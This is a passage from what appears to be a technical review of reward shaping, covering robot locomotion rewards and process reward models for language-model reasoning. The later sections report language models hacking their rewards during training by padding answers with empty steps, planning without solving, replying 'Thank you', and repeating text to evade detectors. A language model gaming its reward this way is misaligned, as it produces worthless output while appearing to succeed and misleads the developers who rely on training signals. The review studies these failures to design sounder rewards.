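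The last step of an episode again causes a problem. If the task gives −1 per step, γ is 0.95 and the estimates start at 0, then b is 1 and every potential falls by 20. Any state that ends the episode therefore brings an extra reward of 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when time ran out, so the agent got this reward wherever it was at that moment. In some runs the agent found the best route very quickly, but in others it kept going back to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

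The same trade-off appears with neural networks. In Mountain Car, which gives −1 per step, a DQN agent learned the best policies when b was 1. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright, and every positive b tested brought its performance close to zero. With γ at 0.99, a b of 1 gives the agent about 100 as soon as the pole falls, which may explain the collapse.

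No constant can give every small step a shaping reward with the right sign. With a positive potential, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative reward. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.005. With a negative potential, the agent can earn a positive reward for small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend potentials that grow exponentially, such as 32 raised to the power of the original potential. Once b has the right value, any rise of more than about 0.003 in the original potential earns a positive reward at γ = 0.99, whatever state the agent is in.

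### Weights on a humanoid robot

When a reward has many terms, the potential-based form may matter more for tuning than for learning speed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. Their baseline reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement, effort and falls. They then added terms for an upright body, a target height and well-placed leg joints, rewarding either each term's value at every step or the change in that value. They trained each version 10 times.

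The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher baseline reward. The variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the baseline. The difference was larger when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one added term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based terms worked much more consistently across this range. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot optimized those terms instead of running well. A high weight on staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

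The limit on how much each form can add to the return helps explain this. At γ = 0.99, a direct term that gives up to w per step can add up to 100w. In potential-based form, the same term adds at most w, however long the robot keeps a good posture. The potential-based form also leaves the robot freer to depart from the designer's guess. The target height was 0.60 metres, and the robot ran at an average of 0.596 metres with the direct height term and 0.639 metres with the potential-based one.

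Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it. Their version, Φ(s') − Φ(s), removes the (γ − 1)Φ term but formally gives up policy invariance. The leftover reward for good posture is small, at most 0.01 per step for an upright body, compared with 5 for the direct term at its tuned weight. Both kinds of shaping also corrected a habit of running with the legs turned inwards. A potential-based term that strictly preserves the best policies could make such a correction only by helping the learner find a better policy than it otherwise would.

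### Potentials from value estimates and other models

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential instead of designing one. They trained DQN on 40 Atari games with six non-zero scales and five runs per setting, then chose the best scale for each game. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. Choosing the scale after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it would with a scale chosen in advance.

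Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, when values are stored in a table, the estimates converge and the ranking of actions stays the same if the shaping scale η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005, but the best scale across the Atari games was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit. For TD(0), a simpler algorithm, they proved that this kind of shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number, so a scale of 2 would triple the learning rate. DQN does not follow this rule exactly, but the experiments used the same nominal learning rate for every scale, so some of the improvement may come from faster updates rather than better guidance.

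A separate model can also supply the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) ask a small vision-language model which of two images of a robot at work is closer to a goal described in words. They train a network on the answers and use the network's score as the potential. They keep the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which earns 1, still brings a positive reward.

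Across seven robot tasks, the model's accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tasks in one benchmark, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. Even so, agents learned faster than with the sparse reward on the five tasks where accuracy was above chance, and slightly faster on the other two. When Müller and Kudenko added a similar learned score directly to the sparse reward, it interfered with learning on three of those five tasks.

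They also replaced the model with a simulated judge of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Learning became faster once at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, agents started more slowly than with the sparse reward, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, since the wrong answers delayed learning without changing the goal. On a harder task or with a smaller training budget, the same delay could prevent an agent from ever succeeding.

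In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one. They argue that using this score as a potential preserves the best policies no matter how wrong the score is, and they checked this on a decision problem with three states. They switched the shaping off in their training experiment because it would have needed about two language model calls per step, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the shaping affects learning speed.

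The guarantee also doesn't always hold for their formula, because it breaks Devlin and Kudenko's rule that the potential added when the agent enters a state must be subtracted when it leaves. For a step from s to s' with current subgoal g, the shaping term is γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g), but if the subgoal then changes to g', the next step subtracts Φ(s', g') instead of Φ(s', g). Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent picks up a key, but only 0.1 once the subgoal changes to opening a door. The agent then keeps a reward of 0.9, before discounting. The program can also revise the plan at regular intervals or when the agent fails, so the total depends on when the subgoal changes and where the agent is at the time, and the agent can influence both. The terms would cancel if the program scored s' against the new subgoal in both steps.

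## Per-step rewards and the length of an episode

The shaping terms so far depended on where the agent was or how it moved. Designers also add the same number to every step, for example a small penalty to make the agent hurry. Over an episode of T steps, a constant c per step adds

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. In a task that never ends, this total is c/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that can end, the total depends on T. A positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and a negative one gives it a reason to end the episode early. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, warn of the first effect in reward functions written by language models. The agent doesn't need a loop between states to profit from a positive constant, because it can collect the reward while standing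 still. A language model that earns a reward for each step of reasoning has a similar incentive to write more steps.

### Standing still and giving up

A *survival bonus* is a fixed positive reward for every step on which the episode has not ended. Designers often use one to teach a robot not to fall. In *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), for example, a simulated one-legged robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and up to 1 more for moving forward at the target speed. Ignoring the smaller terms, standing still earns 1 per step and walking well earns 2. At γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are as follows.

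| Behaviour | Without the bonus | With a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 100 |
| Walking and falling at step 50 | 39 | 79 |
| Walking for 1,000 steps | 100 | 200 |

The best behaviour is the same in both columns, but the bonus makes it harder to learn. An agent early in training will fall when it tries to walk, and with the bonus it gets more reward for standing still unless it can walk for at least 69 steps before falling. Without the bonus, any forward movement gets more reward than standing still. A smaller bonus would also help, since standing still beats walking and falling at step 50 only if the bonus exceeds about 0.65.

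The bonus can also change the best policy if even a skilled robot sometimes falls. If a walking robot falls with probability p at each step, its expected return is 2/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which drops below 100 when p exceeds about 1%. On terrain that dangerous, the bonus changes the best policy from walking to standing still.

A negative constant causes the opposite problem. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step and receives 50 for reaching a target 100 steps away. The discounted penalties add up to −63.4 and the discounted reward is 18.5, so a perfect run returns about −45. Falling over on the first step ends the episode with a return of −1. The reward for the target would have to exceed about 169 for walking there to be better. Even then, a robot that has never reached the target has only experienced returns such as −100 for wandering for 1,000 steps and −1 for falling at once. The penalty doesn't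 cause this problem when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, as in the corridor.

Giving c/(1 − γ) instead of c on the last step of every episode corrects for episode length, because the constant then contributes the same total no matter when the episode ends. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ at 0.99, the last step would carry a penalty of 100. Adding a constant to a potential makes this correction automatically, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments.

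### Simulated walkers that stood still

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes this problem in a widely used set of simulated walking tasks. Four of the tasks give a bonus for each step the agent survives. In one of them, a humanoid earns 5 per step, so it can collect almost 5,000 by standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps, and slightly more than 5,000 if it falls forward at the very end.

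Mania and colleagues' algorithm makes random changes to a simple policy, runs whole episodes with each change, and moves the policy towards the changes that earned the most. With the bonus in place, it found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. They think these were probably local optima, where any small change to the policy lowers the return. To find a walking policy, the algorithm would have had to pass through policies that fall early, which collect less of the bonus than standing still does.

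They therefore subtracted the bonus from the reward during training and restored it only to evaluate the finished policies. The forward reward still encouraged a walking robot to stay upright, because a fall would end that reward. The best humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500, the highest score reported for the task at the time. At most 5,000 of that came from the bonus.

The bonus also made published results hard to interpret. Other researchers counted the humanoid task as solved at scores of 2,500 or 5,280. A motionless humanoid easily passes the first threshold and comes close to the second, so Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead. They suggest that the task designers included the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random. Such policies keep moving, so they may be less likely to settle into standing still.

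### A survival bonus nobody chose

A reward can contain a survival bonus without anyone adding one. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018) found this in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more for moves with a higher D. Researchers had used several formulas to turn D into a reward. The sign of that reward matters because the agent earns nothing after the episode ends.

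| Reward for a move | Sign | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Prolong the episode |
| log D | Never positive | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but mostly negative early in training | End the episode early at first |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first formula with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent follows the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. An ideal discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, the final move a D of 2/3, and the backward move, which the expert never makes, a D of 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the agent's detour returns 2.44. The backward move correctly earns nothing, but the agent still gains from the detour because it earns the reward for the first move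 twice.

To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, they trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent earned a constant 0.69 per step and learned nothing about the expert. It still scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Hopper's reward includes 1 for each step upright, so a robot could score about 1,000 by staying upright for a whole episode without going anywhere. The score on such a task may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent has learned to imitate.

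The same formula failed completely on two tasks that a simulated robot arm had to finish as quickly as possible, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent did not learn to copy the expert, because finishing the task would have ended its rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by adding an extra state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and having the discriminator score it too. If the expert's episodes end in success, the discriminator learns to give this state a high score. If only the agent's episodes end, because it keeps falling, the state gets a low score. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks. They also tried adding the extra state's total value to the last reward as a single sum, as in the correction above, but training was much less stable.

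### Keeping the total positive in legged robots

Engineers usually end an episode when a walking robot falls, partly because a robot on the ground may learn something other than walking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed this rule for a simulated humanoid. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. But ending the episode at a fall may give the robot a reason to fall whenever its total reward is negative.

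With many penalty terms, the total reward for a step can easily fall below zero. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four-legged robots on a weighted sum of nine terms. Following the commanded speed and turning rate perfectly earns 1.5 per second, while the penalty for vertical movement is 4 times the square of its speed, also per second. Bouncing at 0.61 metres per second therefore cancels the full reward for following commands, even without the penalties for effort, jerky motion and collisions. An untrained robot moves badly and earns little, so its total may be below zero on most steps.

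A common solution is to replace every negative total reward for a step with zero. The paper by Rudin and colleagues does not mention this clipping, but LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on the code they released, has an option to use only positive rewards, which is on by default in its *legged robot config*. With clipping, a robot can no longer gain by falling to end the episode early. But totals of −0.1 and −5 both become 0, so the robot can't learn that one is better than the other.

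Clipping can also reward bursts of bad behaviour. Suppose a robot can earn 0.4 on each of two steps by moving gently, or 1 on the first step and −9 on the second by moving violently. Without clipping, the totals are 0.8 and −8, so the gentle motion is better. Clipping raises the −9 to 0, so the violent motion earns 1 in total and becomes the better choice.

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, instead multiply the positive terms by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow:

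total reward = (sum of positive terms) × exp(0.2 × sum of negative terms)

They chose this form to keep the reward positive and discourage the robot from ending episodes early, and they also subtract 10 when its body hits the ground. Following commands perfectly earns 6 per step. If the penalties add up to −10, the ordinary sum is −4 and the clipped sum is 0, but the product, 6 × exp(0.2 × −10), is 0.81. At −15 the product falls to 0.30, so unlike clipping, it still distinguishes bad behaviour from worse. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) uses the same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.2. Margolis and Agrawal were also concerned that a robot overwhelmed by penalties might abandon its task. A weakness of the product is that a robot earning only 0.6 for following commands can lose at most 0.6 to penalties, however violently it moves.

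Both methods also ensure that the reward is never negative, apart from any penalty for falling, and this brings back the incentive to stand still. The strength of that incentive depends on how quickly the reward decreases as the robot departs from its commanded speed. If the command is to go straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a motionless robot still earns 4.1 of the possible 6 under Ji and colleagues' positive terms. Rudin and colleagues' terms decrease faster, and the same robot earns 0.52 of 1.5. In both cases, most of this reward is for not turning.

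This still affects recent robots. According to *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. The paper counters this with a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the commanded speed. In *GeCCo* (2025), an episode ends if the robot makes no progress for 8 seconds. When the rewards are positive, this discourages stalling, because the robot loses the rewards it could have collected afterwards.

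Other recent systems mix the older methods. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total positive. The 14-term and 16-term rewards in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) include a term that counts early endings. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) again multiplies two groups of terms.

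Time limits need separate treatment, because a robot that is still walking when time runs out has not failed. Rudin and colleagues reset robots after 20 seconds, but added the critic's estimate of future rewards to the final step's reward. The robot therefore learns as if the walk continued, and only a fall cuts its rewards short. This raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%.

### Ending rewards to enforce limits

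If a robot's rewards are positive, the designer can use the threat of losing them to replace many penalties. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, do this for limits such as the maximum torque of a motor. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm treats its future rewards as ending with probability δ, although the simulated robot keeps walking. The return becomes

G = r₀(1 − δ₀) + γr₁(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁) + γ²r₂(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) + …

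where r₀ is the reward on the first step. The probability δ grows with the size of the worst violation. It can reach 1 for hard limits, such as those on collisions, while for soft limits its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

The method works only if the rewards are not negative. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per step forever has a return of 100. If it breaks a soft limit at every step, with δ = 0.05, its return falls to 16. With a reward of −1 per step, the same violation would raise its return from −100 to −16, and the robot would learn to break the limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume non-negative rewards, which a designer can obtain by adding a constant. *SoloParkour* (2024) combines the method with a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and clips any total that is still negative.

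Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method with more than 60 constraints on a small four-legged robot, training each version four times. In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a more complicated constrained algorithm, and followed commands better. Ending all future rewards after any violation failed completely, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never gets a reward to learn from.

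On a real robot, the version with a reward for following commands climbed stairs sideways in only 17 of 40 attempts and often did not step onto them. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made following commands a constraint as well, the robot succeeded in 34 of 40. They suggest that this version was more likely to attempt unsafe movements, and it exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.8% of the time versus 0.3%. The first version's avoidance of the stairs is consistent with the effect of the survival bonus, since a robot that stays off the stairs keeps collecting whatever reward it gets for standing still.

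Researchers have since applied this kind of termination to other tasks. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it for robots that walk and handle objects. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints only for operating limits and an energy term to determine the gait. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still describes constrained training for humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

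These terminations can weaken ordinary penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that the factor 1 − δ shrinks everything the robot receives on that step, including penalties. If a power surge incurs a penalty of 2 and also breaks a limit with δ at 0.5, the penalty shrinks to 1. If it breaks a hard limit, the penalty disappears. They therefore replaced each penalty with a bounded reward for good behaviour, such as using little power, so that a violation always reduces the robot's reward.

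In simulated lunar gravity, their four-legged robot placed the end of its arm an average of 3.22 centimetres from the target. It spent up to ten times less time beyond its soft limits than a robot trained without constraints, and it never broke a hard limit. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not measure the effect of rewriting the penalties. Rewriting them also has a drawback, which follows from the constant-reward formula. A robot that stands still uses little power and moves smoothly, so every penalty rewritten as a reward increases its reward for doing nothing. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues limit this risk for the main task by multiplying together the rewards for reaching the target, so a distant robot gets almost nothing from that part of the sum.

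## Step-by-step rewards for language-model reasoning

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Adding these scores to the reward for a correct final answer gives the model more to learn from, but it also rewards the model for writing more steps, much as a survival bonus rewards a robot for staying upright.

### How a model learns to score steps

A PRM is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, often between 0 and 1. Its input is the problem and the solution up to a given step, and the number is an estimate of how likely that step is to be correct.

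Training a PRM requires labelled steps. For PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to maths problems, people labelled the steps by hand. This is expensive, so researchers often generate labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model with 7 billion parameters finish each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step correct if at least one of the eight attempts reached the right answer. The PRM then learns to minimise

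−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

where r is its score and y is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 otherwise. For an incorrect step, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.1.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, the chance that it leads to the right answer. A correct step need not raise that chance. Gao and colleagues' labels measure value, but leniently. If the 7-billion-parameter model can finish a partial solution correctly 25% of the time, at least one of its eight attempts will succeed 90% of the time. An empty next step barely changes these odds, so it will usually be labelled "correct" too.

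### Answers full of empty steps

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the total reward for an answer of K steps was

5 × C + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and r_k is the PRM's score for step k.

Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training on the success reward alone raised accuracy to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data. Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a learned score for the whole answer. Accuracy was 30.57%, almost the same as with the success reward alone,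 probably because that reward already showed whether the answer was right.

The model had learned to pad its answers with short steps, such as "Step ready", and eventually with single words or emoji. The PRM scored some of these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but no score was below zero, so every extra step increased the total. One padded answer had a return of 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5. This resembles the pacing robot's positive reward cycles, except that the text gets longer instead of returning to an earlier state.

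Two common remedies did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues took a normal solution and padded it with nonsense steps, repeats of a middle step or repeats of the last sentence. With a penalty for each step, the padded version could still have a higher return, because an added step raises the total whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Averaging the scores stops them from accumulating, but it also failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times, because repeating a step with an above-average score raises the average.

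### The Clip and Delta rules

Gao and colleagues then designed two rules that limit what the PRM can add to the return. *Clip* ensures that no step can earn a positive process reward. It subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

c_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

A good step earns nothing and a bad one loses something, so padding cannot increase the total.

*Delta* makes the process rewards from any step to the end add up to that step's own score. Let d_k be the reward for step k. The total from step k onwards is d_k plus the total from step k + 1 onwards. If these totals are to equal r_k and r_{k+1}, then r_k = d_k + r_{k+1}, and so

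d_k = r_k − r_{k+1}

The final step gets no process reward, because the success reward already judges it. The step before it therefore gets its full score, d_{K−1} = r_{K−1}. When we add up the rewards from step k, every later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only r_k:

(r_k − r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} − r_{k+2}) + … + r_{K−1} = r_k

The process rewards for a whole answer add up to r₁, which is at most 1 no matter how many steps the model writes. Including the success reward, the return from any step k before the last is r_k + 5C.

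The table applies these rules to eight scores from Gao and colleagues' example of padding, treating them as a complete answer. The last three steps are empty, and η = 0.9 is an illustrative value. Each entry after the score is the total process reward from that step to the end.

| Step | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 5.23 | −2.25 | 0.98 | 0 |
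| 2 | 0.97 | 4.25 | −2.25 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 3.28 | −2.25 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 2.32 | −2.25 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.38 | −2.25 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 6 (empty) | 0.20 | 0.45 | −2.25 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 7 (empty) | 0.12 | 0.25 | −1.55 | 0.12 | −0.78 |
| 8 (empty) | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule corrects a weakness in the other. With Clip alone, the penalties for padding also count against the five good steps before it, and penalties accumulate over a long answer. Delta alone gives the model a small incentive to delay finishing, because another step earns its own score plus the success reward, while the final step earns only the success reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive by making every score zero or negative, and applying Delta next ensures that each step is penalized only for its own fault.

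In the experiment, accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both. The combination prevented the collapse but beat the success reward alone by less than one percentage point. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model always chose the most probable next token, and from +0.4 to +1.8 points when it sampled its answers at random.

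Delta stops the model from accumulating reward through padding, but it can still change the best policy. Although its rewards are differences that telescope, it is not potential-based shaping. A potential-based term would reward a step with its score minus the previous step's, and the total from that step onwards would be the same whichever step the model chose. Under Delta, the total is the score of the chosen step. Suppose two opening steps are equally likely to lead to the right answer, but the PRM scores one 0.98 and the other 0.60. The total is 0.38 higher for the first, which is worth as much as a 7.6-point increase in the chance of a correct answer.

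*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for answers that differ from others in the same GRPO group. The paper presents the bonus as potential-based but does not set the potential to zero at the end of the answer, as policy invariance requires. Apart from discounting, the bonus therefore adds up to the diversity of the finished answer. With an end potential of zero, GRPO would cancel the bonus, so it affects training only because it breaks this condition. Only correct answers receive the bonus, so it cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The method scored 3.2 points higher than GRPO on tests outside mathematics.

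### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, lists the reasons. General reasoning does not divide naturally into steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the PRM would complicate the whole system.

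DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a learned model that scored whole responses for helpfulness, where higher scores could come with worse performance on complex reasoning. Because reward hacking also occurred without step scores, DeepSeek's experience doesn't isolate the effect of adding them up. But its other two objections apply even to a PRM that the language model cannot exploit.

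### Using the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing the step scores is the main cause of the hacking. When people use a PRM to choose the best of several finished answers, they usually compare the answers by their lowest step scores. Reinforcement learning instead adds the scores up, so a model can make up for a serious error with many easy steps.

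Their example is a wrong answer with nine steps. In the first three, the model plans the solution and scores 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. In the other six, it tries to carry out the plan and scores 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Without discounting, the scores add up to 2.54 from the first step onwards, 1.57 from the second and 0.82 from the third. The total from every later step is negative. Training therefore makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely. The model would earn 2.71 if it stopped after the plan, which is more than the 2.54 it earns for the full answer.

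Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step w is the worst of n steps, the return from step t is

- min(r_t, …, r_n) if t is at or before w
- 0 if t is after w

In the example, the seventh step is the worst, so the first seven steps each get a return of −0.70 and the last two get 0. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, so the model can no longer increase its return by padding.

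PURE can use ordinary reinforcement-learning code, because it changes the scores before adding them up:

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the steps. Steps with lower scores get larger weights, and a small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest-scoring step. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the nine transformed scores add up to −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70.

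Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the scores made training collapse at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. PURE reached 49.3% without using any correct answers during reinforcement learning, while a reward for correct answers alone reached 48.3%. On one of the benchmarks, the methods with a PRM matched the accuracy of the answer reward in about 30% as many training steps. This comparison excludes the human labels in PRM800K and the computation needed to run the PRM.

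The best version also checked the final answer on a tenth of the problems and averaged 53.3%, five points more than the answer reward. All but half a point of that lead came from one of the five benchmarks, a small competition test called AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the answer reward scored 60%. The combination also gained 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models, where the improvement was spread more evenly. All these figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any later decline.

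### Hacking that the minimum does not prevent

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the PRM. One was to plan without solving, as in the nine-step example. Another was to write the whole answer as one very long step, which happened when the researchers subtracted an average process reward for every step. If the average is 0.1, an answer in ten steps loses 1.0, while the same answer in one step loses 0.1. The researchers fixed this by calculating the average per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, so that the number of steps no longer affected the deduction.

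The models also learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Using the minimum score may add to this problem, because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. With PURE and no answer checks, this kind of hacking began at training step 270. It eventually occurred in every such experiment, though much later than with summed scores. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented it in the main experiments.

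Those checks did not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, training went well for 360 steps. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive answers that ended correctly. The answer check rewarded them, and the PRM did not detect the repetition. By step 365, accuracy had fallen sharply. Giving such answers no reward for correctness helped little, because the model then produced forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

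### Rewarding progress

DeepSeek had found it hard to judge whether a step is correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, avoid that judgement by measuring how much a step improves the chance of a correct answer. They estimate this chance by letting a second model, the *prover*, finish the solution many times from before and after the step:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

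If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. Repeating the question earns about 0. A useful step earns a reward even if the rest of the answer goes wrong.

If the model being trained is its own prover, the progress reward equals the advantage that policy-gradient training already calculates from the final answers, so it adds no information. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step, so its progress rewards are near 0. Using the strong prover's chance of success as the reward, instead of the change in that chance, is worse because the model gets a high reward for every step that does no damage. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way learned only to rephrase the question.

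A useful prover must succeed noticeably more often after good steps than after bad ones. One way to build such a prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. Suppose its chance of success on one attempt is 5% after one step and 15% after another, a gap of 10 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances rise to 19% and 48%, a gap of 29 points. With 128 attempts, both exceed 99% and the gap almost disappears. Weak provers can also help stronger models. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

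Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the progress reward and added its output to the reward for the answer. Accuracy on maths problems was about 7 points higher than with a learned outcome reward alone, and the models reached the same accuracy with roughly one fifth to one sixth as many training samples. They report gains of only one or two points for earlier PRMs trained on automatic labels.

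The progress reward is closely related to potential-based shaping. Over a complete answer, the changes add up to C − V, where V is the prover's chance of success from the question alone. Every correct answer to a question therefore receives the same total, and padding adds nothing. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If they also credited it with the progress of later steps, those terms would telescope, and the bonus would add no information beyond whether the final answer is correct. Crediting each step separately provides extra guidance but gives up policy invariance, because a step may help the prover without helping the model. Their theory therefore requires that the steps that are good for the prover not differ too much from those that are good for the model.

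### The state of the evidence in 2026

Liu and colleagues, whose survey includes work from 2026, conclude that PRMs are often better than outcome models for choosing among finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards can do better there, partly because step scores are noisier. Yang and colleagues also cite summing step scores as a main cause of hacking, and taking the minimum score instead as a remedy. They add that a model may insert transition words and logical markers that make its reasoning look rigorous.

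Designers still have to guard against padding. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. For a maths problem whose answer is 117, its reward gives 1 for that answer, 0.6 for the common near miss of 118, and the PRM's score for anything else. It then subtracts 0.3 for circular reasoning that does not reach the exact answer. An exact answer therefore gets full credit however the PRM scores the steps. This works well when the designer can list the right answer and the likely near misses, which is rarely possible for open-ended tasks.

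*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding the final answer teaches models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it, since both methods earn the same reward. The paper does not test this in a training experiment, but it recommends penalizing bad reasoning during training.

### Rewards for each turn or tool call

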